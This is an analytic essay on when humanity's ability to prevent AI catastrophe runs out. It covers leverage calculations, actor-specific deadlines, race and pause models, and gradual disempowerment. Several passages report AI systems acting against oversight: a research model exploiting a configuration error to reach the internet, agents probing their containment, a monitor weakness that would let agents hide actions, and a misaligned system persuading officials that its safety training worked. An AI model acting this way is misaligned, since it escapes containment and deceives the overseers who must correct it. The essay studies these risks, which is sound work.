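In the last example, AI is good at persuasion and not much else. Powerful factions use it so effectively that nobody can get governments or AI companies to take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo adds a variant in which the community working on AI risk falls apart or becomes worse at finding out what is true. Its members might then fail to notice their own point of no return, because a group that reasons badly will also misjudge its own influence.

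Humanity as a whole could still avoid catastrophe in all three cases, because the competitors could choose not to deploy their agents and governments could restrict AI. If those choices count as available, the point of no return has not passed under the feasibility definition. It has passed under Kokotajlo's definition, because the people he is writing for can no longer get anyone to make those choices.

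### Why economic growth may come too late as a warning

Forecasters often define the arrival of powerful AI by its effect on the economy, for example by the first time that world output doubles within four years. Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that the point of no return could easily come first. AI would cause both events, but perhaps through different capabilities and with different delays. A system that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but a political faction might still pay for it. Even without political power, a misaligned system might at first only have to convince officials that its safety training had worked and that the people asking for more safeguards were paranoid, which many respected people would probably be saying already.

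Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output didn't pick up much until around 1850. Kokotajlo thinks that by 1700 people elsewhere could do little to prevent Western domination, or at least far less than in 1500. The case shows that conquest can come before rapid growth, but it is weaker evidence that a point of no return had passed by 1700, when the Mughal and Qing empires each ruled more people than any European state. How much they could still have changed depends on decisions they never made. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on such analogies and accepts that the point of no return could also come when growth accelerates, or years afterwards.

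One objection is that a point of no return, unlike economic output, can't be measured. Kokotajlo replies that he would rather work to make the right definition precise than use a precise definition of the wrong thing.

### Leverage

Kokotajlo doesn't give a formula, but one way to make his definition more precise is to define an actor's leverage as

leverage = chance of a good outcome if the actor does its best − expected chance

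A good outcome means that humans keep or regain control. The point of no return has passed when leverage is below a stated number of percentage points and the reason is that too little can still be saved. For the earlier rescue plan, which people probably wouldn't try, the best-response chance is 60 per cent and the expected chance is 3 per cent, so the leverage of all humans acting together is 57 points. That leverage is a strong reason to get the plan tried, but it can't be seen from the expected chance alone.

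The table gives the leverage of all humans acting together in the invented example. The last column shows how much of the remaining risk they would remove if they did their best.

| Month | Best-response chance (%) | Expected chance (%) | Leverage (points) | Share of remaining risk removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 80 | 19 | 95 |
| 6 | 95 | 60 | 35 | 88 |
| 12 | 80 | 35 | 45 | 69 |
| 18 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 44 |
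| 24 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Leverage peaks in month 12, but not because humans have become more powerful. Their best-response chance has dropped from 99 to 80 per cent. Leverage rises because the expected chance has dropped even faster, so there is more for a good response to put right. Nobody should delay a good response in order to reach the peak. Acting well from the start gives a 99 per cent chance of keeping control, and acting well from month 12 gives only 80. (Waiting in order to learn something is a different matter.)

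Humans will also probably never face the situation in month 12. By the same averaging argument, the chance in month 0 of reaching it is at most 31 per cent.

In month 18, a forecaster who requires a 20 per cent expected chance that humanity keeps control of its future would say that the point of no return has passed, yet leverage is 40 points, close to its peak. In month 24, the expected chance is down to 1 per cent, but humans could still add 9 points by doing their best, and few decisions in history can have mattered as much.

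Leverage does not fall below 5 points until month 30. The feasibility definition with a 5 per cent minimum gave the same date. The two definitions will usually give similar dates late in a catastrophe, because the expected chance is near zero by then and subtracting it from the best-response chance changes little. The leverage of a single lab or government falls below 5 points sooner.

### The falling ball

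A critic on the online forum LessWrong objected to Kokotajlo's essay. The critic agreed that a disaster has to be prevented before it happens, but thought Kokotajlo had treated the point of no return as a feature of the world. In the critic's view, it is part of the planner's model of the world and exists only relative to a class of interventions.

The ball and net mentioned earlier come from this objection. The ball gains 9.8 kilogram metres per second of momentum every second, so a net that can hold 49 can catch it only during the first 5 seconds of its fall, compared with about 2 for the weaker net in that example. If someone drops the ball from 150 metres, it lands after about 5.5 seconds, ignoring air resistance. Using the stronger net doesn't change when the ball would land, but it moves the last chance to catch it from 3.5 seconds before impact to half a second before.

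The critic worried that people might use the date to decide how strong a net to buy, when the date itself depends on the net's strength. Similarly, a charity can't decide which safety research to fund by using a forecast that it will be too late after 2032, if the forecast assumes that none of that research will succeed. The charity needs a separate deadline for each option, like those the climate researchers calculated for different speeds of emission cuts.

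The critic was right that the date depends on the available interventions, but that doesn't mean it exists only in the planner's model. Once we specify the weaker net, the ball becomes too fast for it after 2 seconds, whether or not anyone has done the calculation. A planner can still be wrong about the date, for example if nobody has tested the net. Most interventions for AI are untested, so forecasters may disagree about the date even after agreeing on who is acting and what actions are available.

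### Measuring from the present

Kokotajlo agreed with most of the criticism and said he hadn't meant the point of no return to be an objective fact about the world. His definition referred to a "we", meaning a group or even a single person whose current influence could fall drastically.

The critic replied that someone as pessimistic as Kokotajlo should think most of the loss had already happened. On this view, some of it came when OpenAI launched, some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener failed to drop everything and work on alignment in 1960, and some when the ancient Greeks didn't discover natural selection. Kokotajlo answered that he had meant his definition to rule this out. It measures the loss from the influence people have *now*, so the point of no return comes when they lose most of that influence.

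This answer makes sense for choosing a career, since nobody can use influence they have already lost. It works badly for judging whether a scenario or incident is already past the point of no return. Suppose that point comes when humans have lost more than half of the leverage they have at the time of the analysis. An analyst in month 12 starts from 45 points of leverage and puts the point of no return in month 24, when 9 are left. An analyst in month 24 starts from those 9 and puts it in month 30. The calculation always places the point of no return in the future, even when it is done in the middle of a takeover.

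Either a fixed starting date or a fixed level, such as 5 points, solves this problem. Kokotajlo's wording fits both approaches. In the first essay he writes of losing the ability to reduce risk "significantly", which suggests a fixed level, and in the second of losing "most of our ability", which requires a starting point to compare with.

The two still disagreed about whether the concept is worth using. The critic expects influence in the real world to be so complicated that no single moment will stand out, and would find it surprising if one did. Kokotajlo had allowed for a gradual loss at the end of his first essay, and in the second he says it is probably what will happen. The critic thought this should have been the main point instead of a closing caveat. The critic also complained that influence belongs to the planner's model, but Kokotajlo thought most readers already knew this and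 that spelling it out wouldn't have improved the essay much. Another participant defended the concept as a warning against bad plans, because people will lose much of their influence well before the catastrophe and a plan that assumes otherwise won't work. That defence holds even without an exact date, as long as leverage falls well before the catastrophe, as it does in the example.

### When low leverage is misleading

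Leverage is also close to zero when humans are already safe. If the expected chance is 99.5 per cent and the best-response chance is 99.9, leverage is 0.4 points, less than during the open takeover in month 30. An analyst who looked only at leverage would think that the safer world was further past the point of no return. The expected chance distinguishes the two cases, and so does the share of remaining risk that people could remove, which is 80 per cent in the safe world and about 1 per cent in the takeover.

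For the same reason, a fall in leverage can be good news. Suppose governments commit to a shutdown plan in month 18, which raises the expected chance from 10 to 45 per cent and leaves the best-response chance at 50. Leverage drops from 40 points to 5 because governments have already made most of the possible improvement.

Reliable people can also seem to have very little leverage. Suppose humans have a 70 per cent chance of keeping control if a certain safety team does its job and a 40 per cent chance if it doesn't, and the team is 90 per cent likely to do it. The expected chance is then 67 per cent, so the team's leverage is only 3 points, even though doing its job raises the chance by 30. If the team concluded from this that it no longer mattered and stopped working, the chance would drop to 40 per cent. Leverage measures how much an actor could improve on what it will probably do. To measure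 how much depends on the actor, we have to compare its best action with doing nothing, which may be closer to what Kokotajlo meant by an ability to reduce risk.

### New knowledge and new plans

In the same discussion, one reader described two ways people's influence might change over time. They might have a little influence today and less every year, until only a miracle would help. Or they might barely understand the problem today and be able to do more later, once they understand it better. Both could be true at once, and influence would then rise or fall depending on which effect was stronger.

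Suppose that a rogue AI system is running in one of two data centres and that a government can cut the power to only one of them. Humans have an 80 per cent chance of regaining control if the government picks the right one, and a 40 per cent chance if it picks the wrong one or does nothing. Everyone expects it to do nothing. Guessing would raise the chance from 40 to 60 per cent, so the government's leverage is 20 points. If an engineer unexpectedly finds out where the system is, leverage doubles to 40. But if the government could have counted on the engineer to find out in time, its best plan was to wait for the answer, and its leverage was close to 40 from the beginning. Anyone estimating leverage therefore has to specify whether "best action" means the best thing to do today or the best plan from today onwards.

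*What's going on with 'crunch time'?*, a forum post from January 2023, says that some decisions affect the outcome more than others, and that some are easier to influence, depending on who you are and whom you know. The important decisions might come in one concentrated period, which people call crunch time, or in several bursts, or decisions might matter steadily less as humans lose power. The post also notes that a concentrated period is of little use to people who don't know they are in it, for instance because a lab is keeping the key information private.

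Leverage also depends on which plans people have thought of. The figure of 40 points in month 18 is based on humans finding the best plan open to them. If the best plan anyone has proposed would raise the chance from 10 to only 14 per cent, leverage will look like 4 points, and an analyst with a 5-point threshold will conclude that the point of no return has passed. Humans would then give up the 40 points because they hadn't thought of a plan they could have found in time. Failing to find a better plan is weak evidence that none exists if a few people have searched for a week, and much stronger evidence if thousands of engineers have searched for a year.

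According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo is executive director of the AI Futures Project and has co-written one such plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). If a plan like this is workable and new, publishing it gives governments leverage they couldn't have used before, even though the AI systems haven't changed.

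## Naming whose point of no return is meant

A date for the point of no return has to specify an actor, because it can be too late for one actor but not for another. By month 12 of the invented example, a new plan would be of little use to the lab that built the agents, but one government could still do a great deal with it. Chin and colleagues argue that control, too, is always relative to who holds it and at what level, so one group can be in control of a situation in which another has lost it. They distinguish individuals, coordinated groups such as companies and states, and humanity as a whole.

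### What a lab, a government and humanity can do

A lab's power over a model comes mostly from being the one that runs it. The lab can stop training, retrain a model that turned out badly or withdraw it from customers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for restricting access to the most capable models, lists other things a developer can do with a model it hosts, including monitoring how people use it, investigating abuse and updating the safeguards. The lab can't do any of this with copies that run elsewhere.

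A government can deal with machines it doesn't own by ordering companies to switch them off, seizing a data centre or cutting its power, or negotiating with other governments about machines abroad. But governments are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a day to say hello to another tree. If a law takes 12 months to pass and must be in force by month 18, the government has to start on it by month 6.

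Humanity as a whole can also do things that require agreement, such as shutting down the agents everywhere at once. But Chin and colleagues point out that humanity, unlike a large organisation, has no central authority or explicit objectives. It comes closest to setting shared goals through the United Nations and international treaties. Chin and colleagues suggest that the slowness of these processes may be a virtue, because it leaves time to check whether a new goal is a good one. But that slowness would be a serious handicap against agents that spread within months. No one can order the full cooperation that the best-response chance assumes, either.

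### Three dates for the invented example

The table shows each actor's leverage, meaning how many percentage points its best action would add to the expected chance of keeping or regaining control.

| Month | The lab alone | One government alone | All humans together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 10 | 19 |
| 6 | 15 | 25 | 35 |
| 12 | 2 | 25 | 45 |
| 18 | 0 | 15 | 40 |
| 24 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

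With a cut-off of 5 points, the point of no return is month 12 for the lab, month 24 for the government and month 30 for humanity.

In month 0 the lab alone could achieve almost as much as all humans together. The lab's and the government's figures add up to 27, more than the joint figure of 19, because each could prevent much of the same harm. If the lab never deploys the agents, for example, the government has little left to prevent. In month 12 the two figures again add up to 27, but the joint figure is 45. Some of the difference comes from what other companies and governments could do, and some may come from measures that only work if several actors take them at once.

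The lab can still be useful after its own point of no return. Suppose that in month 12 the government's best effort gives a 60 per cent chance of regaining control, or 68 per cent if the lab's engineers explain how the agents work. The engineers' help adds 8 points if the government is doing its best, but only 2 if the government behaves as expected. If the engineers stopped helping because the lab's point of no return had passed, even the government's best effort would leave the chance at 60 per cent.

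Assumptions about how others will act must also cover how they would react to what the actor does. A lab that could persuade the government to intervene by publishing its evidence has more leverage than one whose warnings everybody ignores.

### Why the joint date may be out of reach

Suppose that copies of the agents are running in ten countries, and that a shutdown succeeds only if all ten governments take part. If each is 80 per cent likely to take part, independently of the others, the chance that all ten do is about 11 per cent. A government that guarantees its own participation raises this to 13 per cent, so its leverage is less than 3 points. If the point of no return is set at leverage below 5 points, each government is past its own, even though all ten acting together could raise the chance of success by 89 points.

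The gap between joint and individual leverage widens as governments become less willing to take part. If each is 20 per cent likely to do so, joint leverage is almost 100 points and each government's individual leverage is practically zero. So joint leverage can be very high even when nobody is in a position to bring the solution about.

Competition can have a similar effect on labs. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. The numbers are illustrative, and several come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. When all three race, each uses half its computing power to make its models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If one lab almost stops this research, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and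 the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. If a common rule makes all three almost stop, it falls to 6 per cent.

All three labs would be better off under the common rule, but they wouldn't keep a voluntary promise to follow it. Each lab could improve its chance of winning the prize by speeding up, and it counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds. In Gan's model, a racing lab accepts another month's delay only if the delay reduces the hazard by 33 times as much as would justify it under the common rule. A government could impose such a rule, but the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, doesn't. The accord is voluntary and covers safety controls and audits, not the speed of development, so in the model the labs keep racing.

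Two states that agree to pause AI development may not be able to sustain the agreement. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), computing power keeps growing throughout, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a state that secretly resumed development would reach the old frontier and the less time its rival would have to respond. Deterring this takes more and more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than one of the states gains from cooperating. In the main example, that happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. The pause proposed in *AI 2040: Plan A* would last five years, so it would need more favorable conditions than any of these cases.

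After 18.9 months, a joint pause might still reduce the risk, but neither state could rely on the other to keep to it. An analyst who asks only what joint action could achieve will therefore date the joint point of no return too late for practical purposes.

Agreement might also become harder as the technology advances. In a model of two competing states, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that certainty that superintelligence can be built encourages racing, while moderate uncertainty makes a pause rational in more cases. If so, evidence that superintelligence is close could make states see less reason to agree to a pause.

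### When a lab publishes a model's weights

A lab that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its leverage over that model at once. The lab can release a corrected version, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it can't guarantee anyone will adopt it, whereas a company that hosts its own model can apply a fix for every user. People who have downloaded the weights can remove the safety mechanisms, build the model into an agent and pass it on without the lab's knowledge. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that this makes what a developer does before release more important.

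Others can still limit the harm. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the main remaining options are for the platforms that distribute models and the companies that deploy them to check who their customers are and monitor what they do. Researchers are also developing watermarks that survive modification and ways to tell which published model a modified version came from. These methods can help a platform find copies, but they do little about someone running a model privately.

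In the earlier hospital-network example, the developer could not undo the release from January onward, but the hospitals could still have prevented the attack. A staged release, which the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes as opening access gradually, would have let both the developer and the hospitals see how people used the model before the irreversible step.

How much the lab gives up also depends on what other labs have already published. OpenAI tested its gpt-oss-120b model before publishing the weights in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological risks, and that the leading open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. Withholding the weights would have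 kept little of that knowledge from the public. The decision would matter much more for a model far ahead of any already published.

### When a lab pauses alone

A lab that pauses training can still choose what to do next, but the pause may achieve little if its rivals are close behind. They may need more or less time to catch up than the number of months they are behind. In Gan's model of two countries, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. At first, 81 per cent of the follower's progress comes from the leader's ideas, but it gains less from them as the gap closes. A follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. The six-month lag is an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project's example.

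Evidence about the real lag is mixed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the gap between the best open-weight and closed models has narrowed since January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. But these comparisons are from 2025, and test scores don't show directly how many months separate the models. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto argued in September 2026 that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. If he is right, a pause by one of them would mostly benefit the other, but a pause by both could gain a good deal of time.

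OpenAI paused twice in 2026. Heath (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* points to a security incident involving the company's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to early signs that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

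In September OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Outsiders could only partly check the result. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had since patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't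 verified this.

The September pause shows that a lab can do something useful alone. Only OpenAI could repair its own containment, and it could do so no matter how close its rivals were. But the pause is weak evidence about whether one lab can slow the whole field, because 11 days is short even compared with a lead of a few months.

After OpenAI's first pause began and before its second, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs must slow how quickly they make their models more capable. He also warned that not building AI might leave it to authoritarian powers. The only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own was to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Limits on the speed of progress would come from coordination among companies in democratic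 countries, and later from an agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei added that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

The plan suggests that Amodei thinks slowing down alone would achieve little. He puts more weight on how each company builds its models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that when many actors can build powerful AI, much depends on the developers' safeguards and on whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong.

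Outsiders have reason to check a company's judgement that pausing alone would be useless. The company may be right, but it also has a commercial interest in believing so. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. In Gan's model of competing labs, one lab's restraint is worth 18 points, well above the 5-point cut-off.

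The joint slowdown that Amodei wanted made little progress with governments that month. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook", although *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that all states prefer coordinated restraint to a race with an uncertain winner. Either government could change its mind, so their refusals make a joint slowdown less likely but don't change what one could achieve.

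### The usual order and its exceptions

Humanity's point of no return can't come before a lab's or a government's if all three use the same cut-off, because joint leverage is never lower than any one actor's. If joint leverage has fallen below 5 points because too little can still be saved, each actor's leverage is below 5 points too.

A lab's point of no return usually comes before a government's, because copies of a system spread beyond the lab's machines while they are still within reach of the government's police and courts. But suppose that a lab secretly holds the only copy of a dangerous system, and that deleting it would raise the chance of keeping control from 50 to 95 per cent. If nobody else knows about the system or could do better than deleting it, the lab has 45 percentage points of leverage, the same as humanity as a whole. The government has none, although it would gain some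 as soon as an employee told it what to look for. The lab's special position would end if someone stole the weights or a rival built an equivalent system.

A government's own choices can also cause it to lose its leverage before the lab does. If it lets agents run its police and power grid, officials may be unable to enforce any order against the agents even while the lab can still switch them off with a shutdown command.

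### When one state regains control

Suppose in month 20 one government regains control of all the agents on its territory, while copies keep running everywhere else. That country has recovered, at least for the moment, but humanity has not. Humanity's prospects may still have improved, because people now have a safe place from which to help other countries. But if the agents abroad keep growing stronger, the country may lose control again.

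The case is harder when one government gains command of every agent in the world, much like the dozen officials in the earlier example. If the other countries can never regain their influence, they have passed a point of no return, but the winning state has not.

The figures in the example are for control by "humans", so it's unclear whether control by a single state counts as success. If a quarter of the government's 60 per cent chance in month 12 comes from futures where that government alone commands the agents for ever, someone in another country might reasonably put the chance of a good outcome at 45 per cent. A forecaster should therefore state whether such control counts.

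A policy that protects one state can endanger everyone else. A government that fears domination by a rival may race to protect its own influence, even though racing makes it more likely that all humans lose control. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan finds that even some limits on a leading country's labs raise the risk for the world while lowering that country's own risk of causing a catastrophe. They slow the leader late in development, when a rival that is still racing can catch up with very capable systems of its own. A government that looked only at the risk from its own labs would still adopt these limits.

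## Choosing between a date and a period of decline

In the invented example, every actor's point of no return has a date because the table gives a figure every six months and the cut-off is fixed. A date gives a planner almost all the useful information if the chances collapse within a week, but it is less informative if they shrink over decades, because two careful analysts could then choose dates ten years apart while agreeing about what happened.

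### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In a decisive catastrophe, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. For instance, a system told to make paperclips might seize computers to do it better, use them to seize factories and power stations, and soon be too strong for anyone to stop. In an accumulative catastrophe, many less powerful AI systems do smaller kinds of damage that add up and weaken society, until some triggering event causes a collapse from which people can't recover.

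Kasirzadeh cites Ord as a supporter of the decisive view because he writes that an existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". But a decisive moment need not be abrupt. The last year in which people could have reversed a slow decline would be decisive even if nobody noticed it. Barrett and colleagues treat the contrast as one of speed, although Kasirzadeh's distinction is as much about causes. The cause doesn't determine the speed, since a single system might need years to conquer the world and a dozen small failures might combine in an afternoon.

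Her main example of an accumulative catastrophe is set in 2040. She calls it the "perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of the harms involved, which include manipulation, surveillance and economic destabilisation. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI-generated propaganda and faked videos pollute public debate until rational discussion is nearly impossible.
2. Criminals hijack household devices and use them to attack power grids, while small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.
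3. Governments, including democratic ones, watch people constantly. People censor themselves and stop trusting institutions.
4. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth.
5. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash and riots break out.
6. Distrust hampers every attempt to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks fail, governments are too busy at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

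The cyberattack has an exact date, but a healthier society might have recovered from the same attack. As an invented example, suppose such an attack has a 10 per cent chance of happening each year, and the chance that society couldn't recover from one rises from 1 to 50 per cent over ten years. The yearly risk of an unrecoverable collapse then rises from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Nearly all of that increase can happen before any attack, while people could still reverse the decline. Reporting only the date of the attack leaves out the ten years in which prevention would have worked.

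Kasirzadeh's argument is weakest on why the collapse would be permanent. She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. That explains why a collapse might reach every country, but not why the survivors' descendants couldn't rebuild. She says the hypothesis still needs testing with computer simulations, but sees no inherent reason to think it less plausible than the decisive one.

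Bales (2025) makes a related argument in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, but deliberately leaves out any takeover. He assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent has unlimited ambitions. Even then, he argues, harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment could interact and do far more damage together than they would separately. He claims only that a catastrophe of this kind is plausible enough to study. He also sets aside benefits such as better cyber defence, so his argument doesn't show how likely such a catastrophe is.

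### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any crash or attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humans could gradually lose their influence even while each AI system does what its owner asks.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why the economy, culture and the state serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. Another is that the systems can't run without people. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence does more than deliberate steering to keep the systems responsive to people, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

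In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of it. Companies produce what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI systems did the work, that money would by default stop going to people, and companies would have less reason to produce anything for them. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. Rising pay is therefore weak evidence that workers will keep their economic influence.

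Culture depends on people too. Very harmful ideologies have so far limited their own spread, because communities that adopt them tend to fail. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology however much it harmed humans. Kulveit and colleagues see a mostly harmless early case in "Sydney", a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in another company's model.

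Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. AI could free a government from all three kinds of dependence by producing the wealth it taxes, running its offices and staffing its police and army.

This outcome can happen even if nobody wants it, because a company that insists on human decisions may lose business to faster competitors, and a state that won't automate its army may fall behind its rivals.

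The losses also reinforce each other. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Attempts to fix one loss can also worsen another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people still have enough to live on, but they depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people can't count on a healthy state to rescue a failing economy, or on a healthy economy to rescue a failing state.

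"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two degrees of the final loss of human influence. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever and still vote, but have little effect on what happens. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs.

### Whether the loss would be irreversible

Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment "effectively irreversible" because it would take away the means people have often used to bring down bad governments. A strike achieves nothing if nobody needs the workers, automated soldiers don't refuse orders to shoot, and AI surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it starts.

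The Iranian revolution shows how much those means can matter. The Shah's government was funded largely by oil revenue, which should have made it less dependent on its people. But oil workers went on strike in late 1978, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral. Neither would have happened if the oilfields and the army had been automated.

Kulveit and colleagues also think people may not recognise the harm in time, since the economy could be booming. A country that did recognise it and restricted AI would give up growth and lose global influence to countries without such restrictions.

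These are good reasons to expect reversal to get harder, but they don't show it would become impossible. In the relative version, people keep formal authority over the systems and could presumably still take back many decisions if everyone agreed to use it. The best-response chance could therefore stay high for years after the expected chance had become very low. "Effectively irreversible" is a reasonable description under the probability definition but may be wrong under the feasibility definition. Kulveit and colleagues list where any thresholds lie as an open research question, and they think people can still intervene today.

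### Objections to gradual disempowerment

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response published online, asks why people couldn't deal with these problems as they emerge. It also guesses that the problems are about ten times less likely to cause disaster than misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. That guess is relevant to how much attention the risk deserves, but not to whether people could undo the loss if it happened.

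The same response questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. Humans are often selfish and incompetent, and AI systems that shared human goals might decide better and even give people more effective control over events. Such a handover passes a point of no return if people can't take the decisions back; otherwise they have only delegated them. An irreversible handover might still turn out well, but people need to be right about the systems' goals beforehand, because they won't be able to correct a mistake.

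Other critics, in online discussions of the paper, argued that well-aligned AI would largely solve the problem. If everyone had an AI adviser that reliably served them, it would warn them about policies that would cost them influence. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that even perfectly loyal advisers might not overcome problems that require cooperation. For example, brilliant AI diplomats for states in an arms race might compete to make binding threats first instead of negotiating a settlement. The co-author was not certain, and said this depends on whether cooperation gets easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together. There is no direct evidence on this yet. If cooperation gets easier, a slow loss could be much more recoverable than an abrupt takeover, because people would have time and good advice.

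The suggestion that people could respond to problems as they emerge has some historical support. Societies slowly learned to cope with spam and to recognise the dangers of social media, but this approach works only if the problem leaves people able to respond.

### Disempowerment spirals

Some problems become harder to stop as they get worse. *Disempowerment spirals* (Douglas and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which a threat weakens someone's capacity to respond to that same threat. For example, a criminal gang taking over a city intimidates witnesses and bribes police officers, and each success leaves fewer people who can stop the next one. The paper offers this pattern as one explanation of why people might not stop something that was clearly getting worse.

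They distinguish three capacities that a threat can weaken:

- Reasoning capacity is the ability to notice a problem and work out what to do. Infiltrators in an intelligence service weaken it when they tamper with information.
- Implementation capacity is the ability to carry out a response. A country loses some of it when bombing destroys its semiconductor factories.
- Coordination capacity is a group's ability to act together. Political polarisation weakens it by destroying trust.

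The invented example involves all three. A lab that doesn't know about copies outside its machines lacks reasoning capacity. A government that can't switch off the agents without shutting down hospitals lacks implementation capacity. Governments that agree on a shutdown but argue over who should pay for it lack coordination capacity. Knowing which capacity is failing matters because better monitoring would help the lab but not a government that already knows about the problem and can't act.

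In most of the cases Douglas and Cotton-Barratt considered, the damage was broad and left the victim exposed to other threats. HIV destroys the immune system, and patients then die of infections that would otherwise be minor. A country that has lost the ability to respond to its AI systems may likewise mishandle the next pandemic, so analysts who assess threats one at a time will tend to underestimate the danger.

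Early in a spiral, people may still be able to bring the threat under control. Later, this can become impossible without outside help. Douglas and Cotton-Barratt think that the critical threshold between these stages usually comes well before the final loss, and that people usually can't tell exactly when they cross it. Someone in a cult may become too isolated to leave long before the cult has taken everything they own. A city overrun by gangs can hope for help from the national police, but humanity as a whole has no outside source of help.

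A single spiral can also have several critical thresholds. In a pandemic, Douglas and Cotton-Barratt distinguish the points at which people can no longer contain the disease, economic development is permanently set back, key institutions are lost, and humanity dies out. In the invented example, people might first lose the chance to keep the agents inside the lab, then to switch them off easily, and eventually to switch them off at all. These thresholds could be years apart. One AI safety researcher has guessed that an irrecoverable loss of control could be one to five years away but human extinction 10 to 20 years away, partly because robotics is difficult.

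Douglas and Cotton-Barratt think most existential risks would involve a spiral of this kind, but say they have no tight argument for it. Their examples are analogies, and spirals don't always run out of control. Depression makes it harder to seek help, yet many people recover. The outcome depends on whether each loss of capacity causes a smaller or a larger one. If people lose 10 per cent of their original capacity, and every loss causes another half as large, the total never exceeds 20 per cent. If every loss instead causes a slightly larger one, the decline continues until nothing is left.

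### How to report a gradual loss

Whether to give a date or an interval depends on how precisely anyone could know the date. A rough rule is

error in the date ≈ error in the estimated chance ÷ speed at which the chance is falling

A single date would be fine for a sudden takeover but misleading for a slow decline. Suppose an estimate of the best-response chance could be wrong by 10 percentage points either way. If the chance is falling by 2 points a year, the estimated date on which it crosses any given level could be wrong by five years either way. If a takeover cuts the chance by 70 points in a month, the date could be wrong by only about four days.

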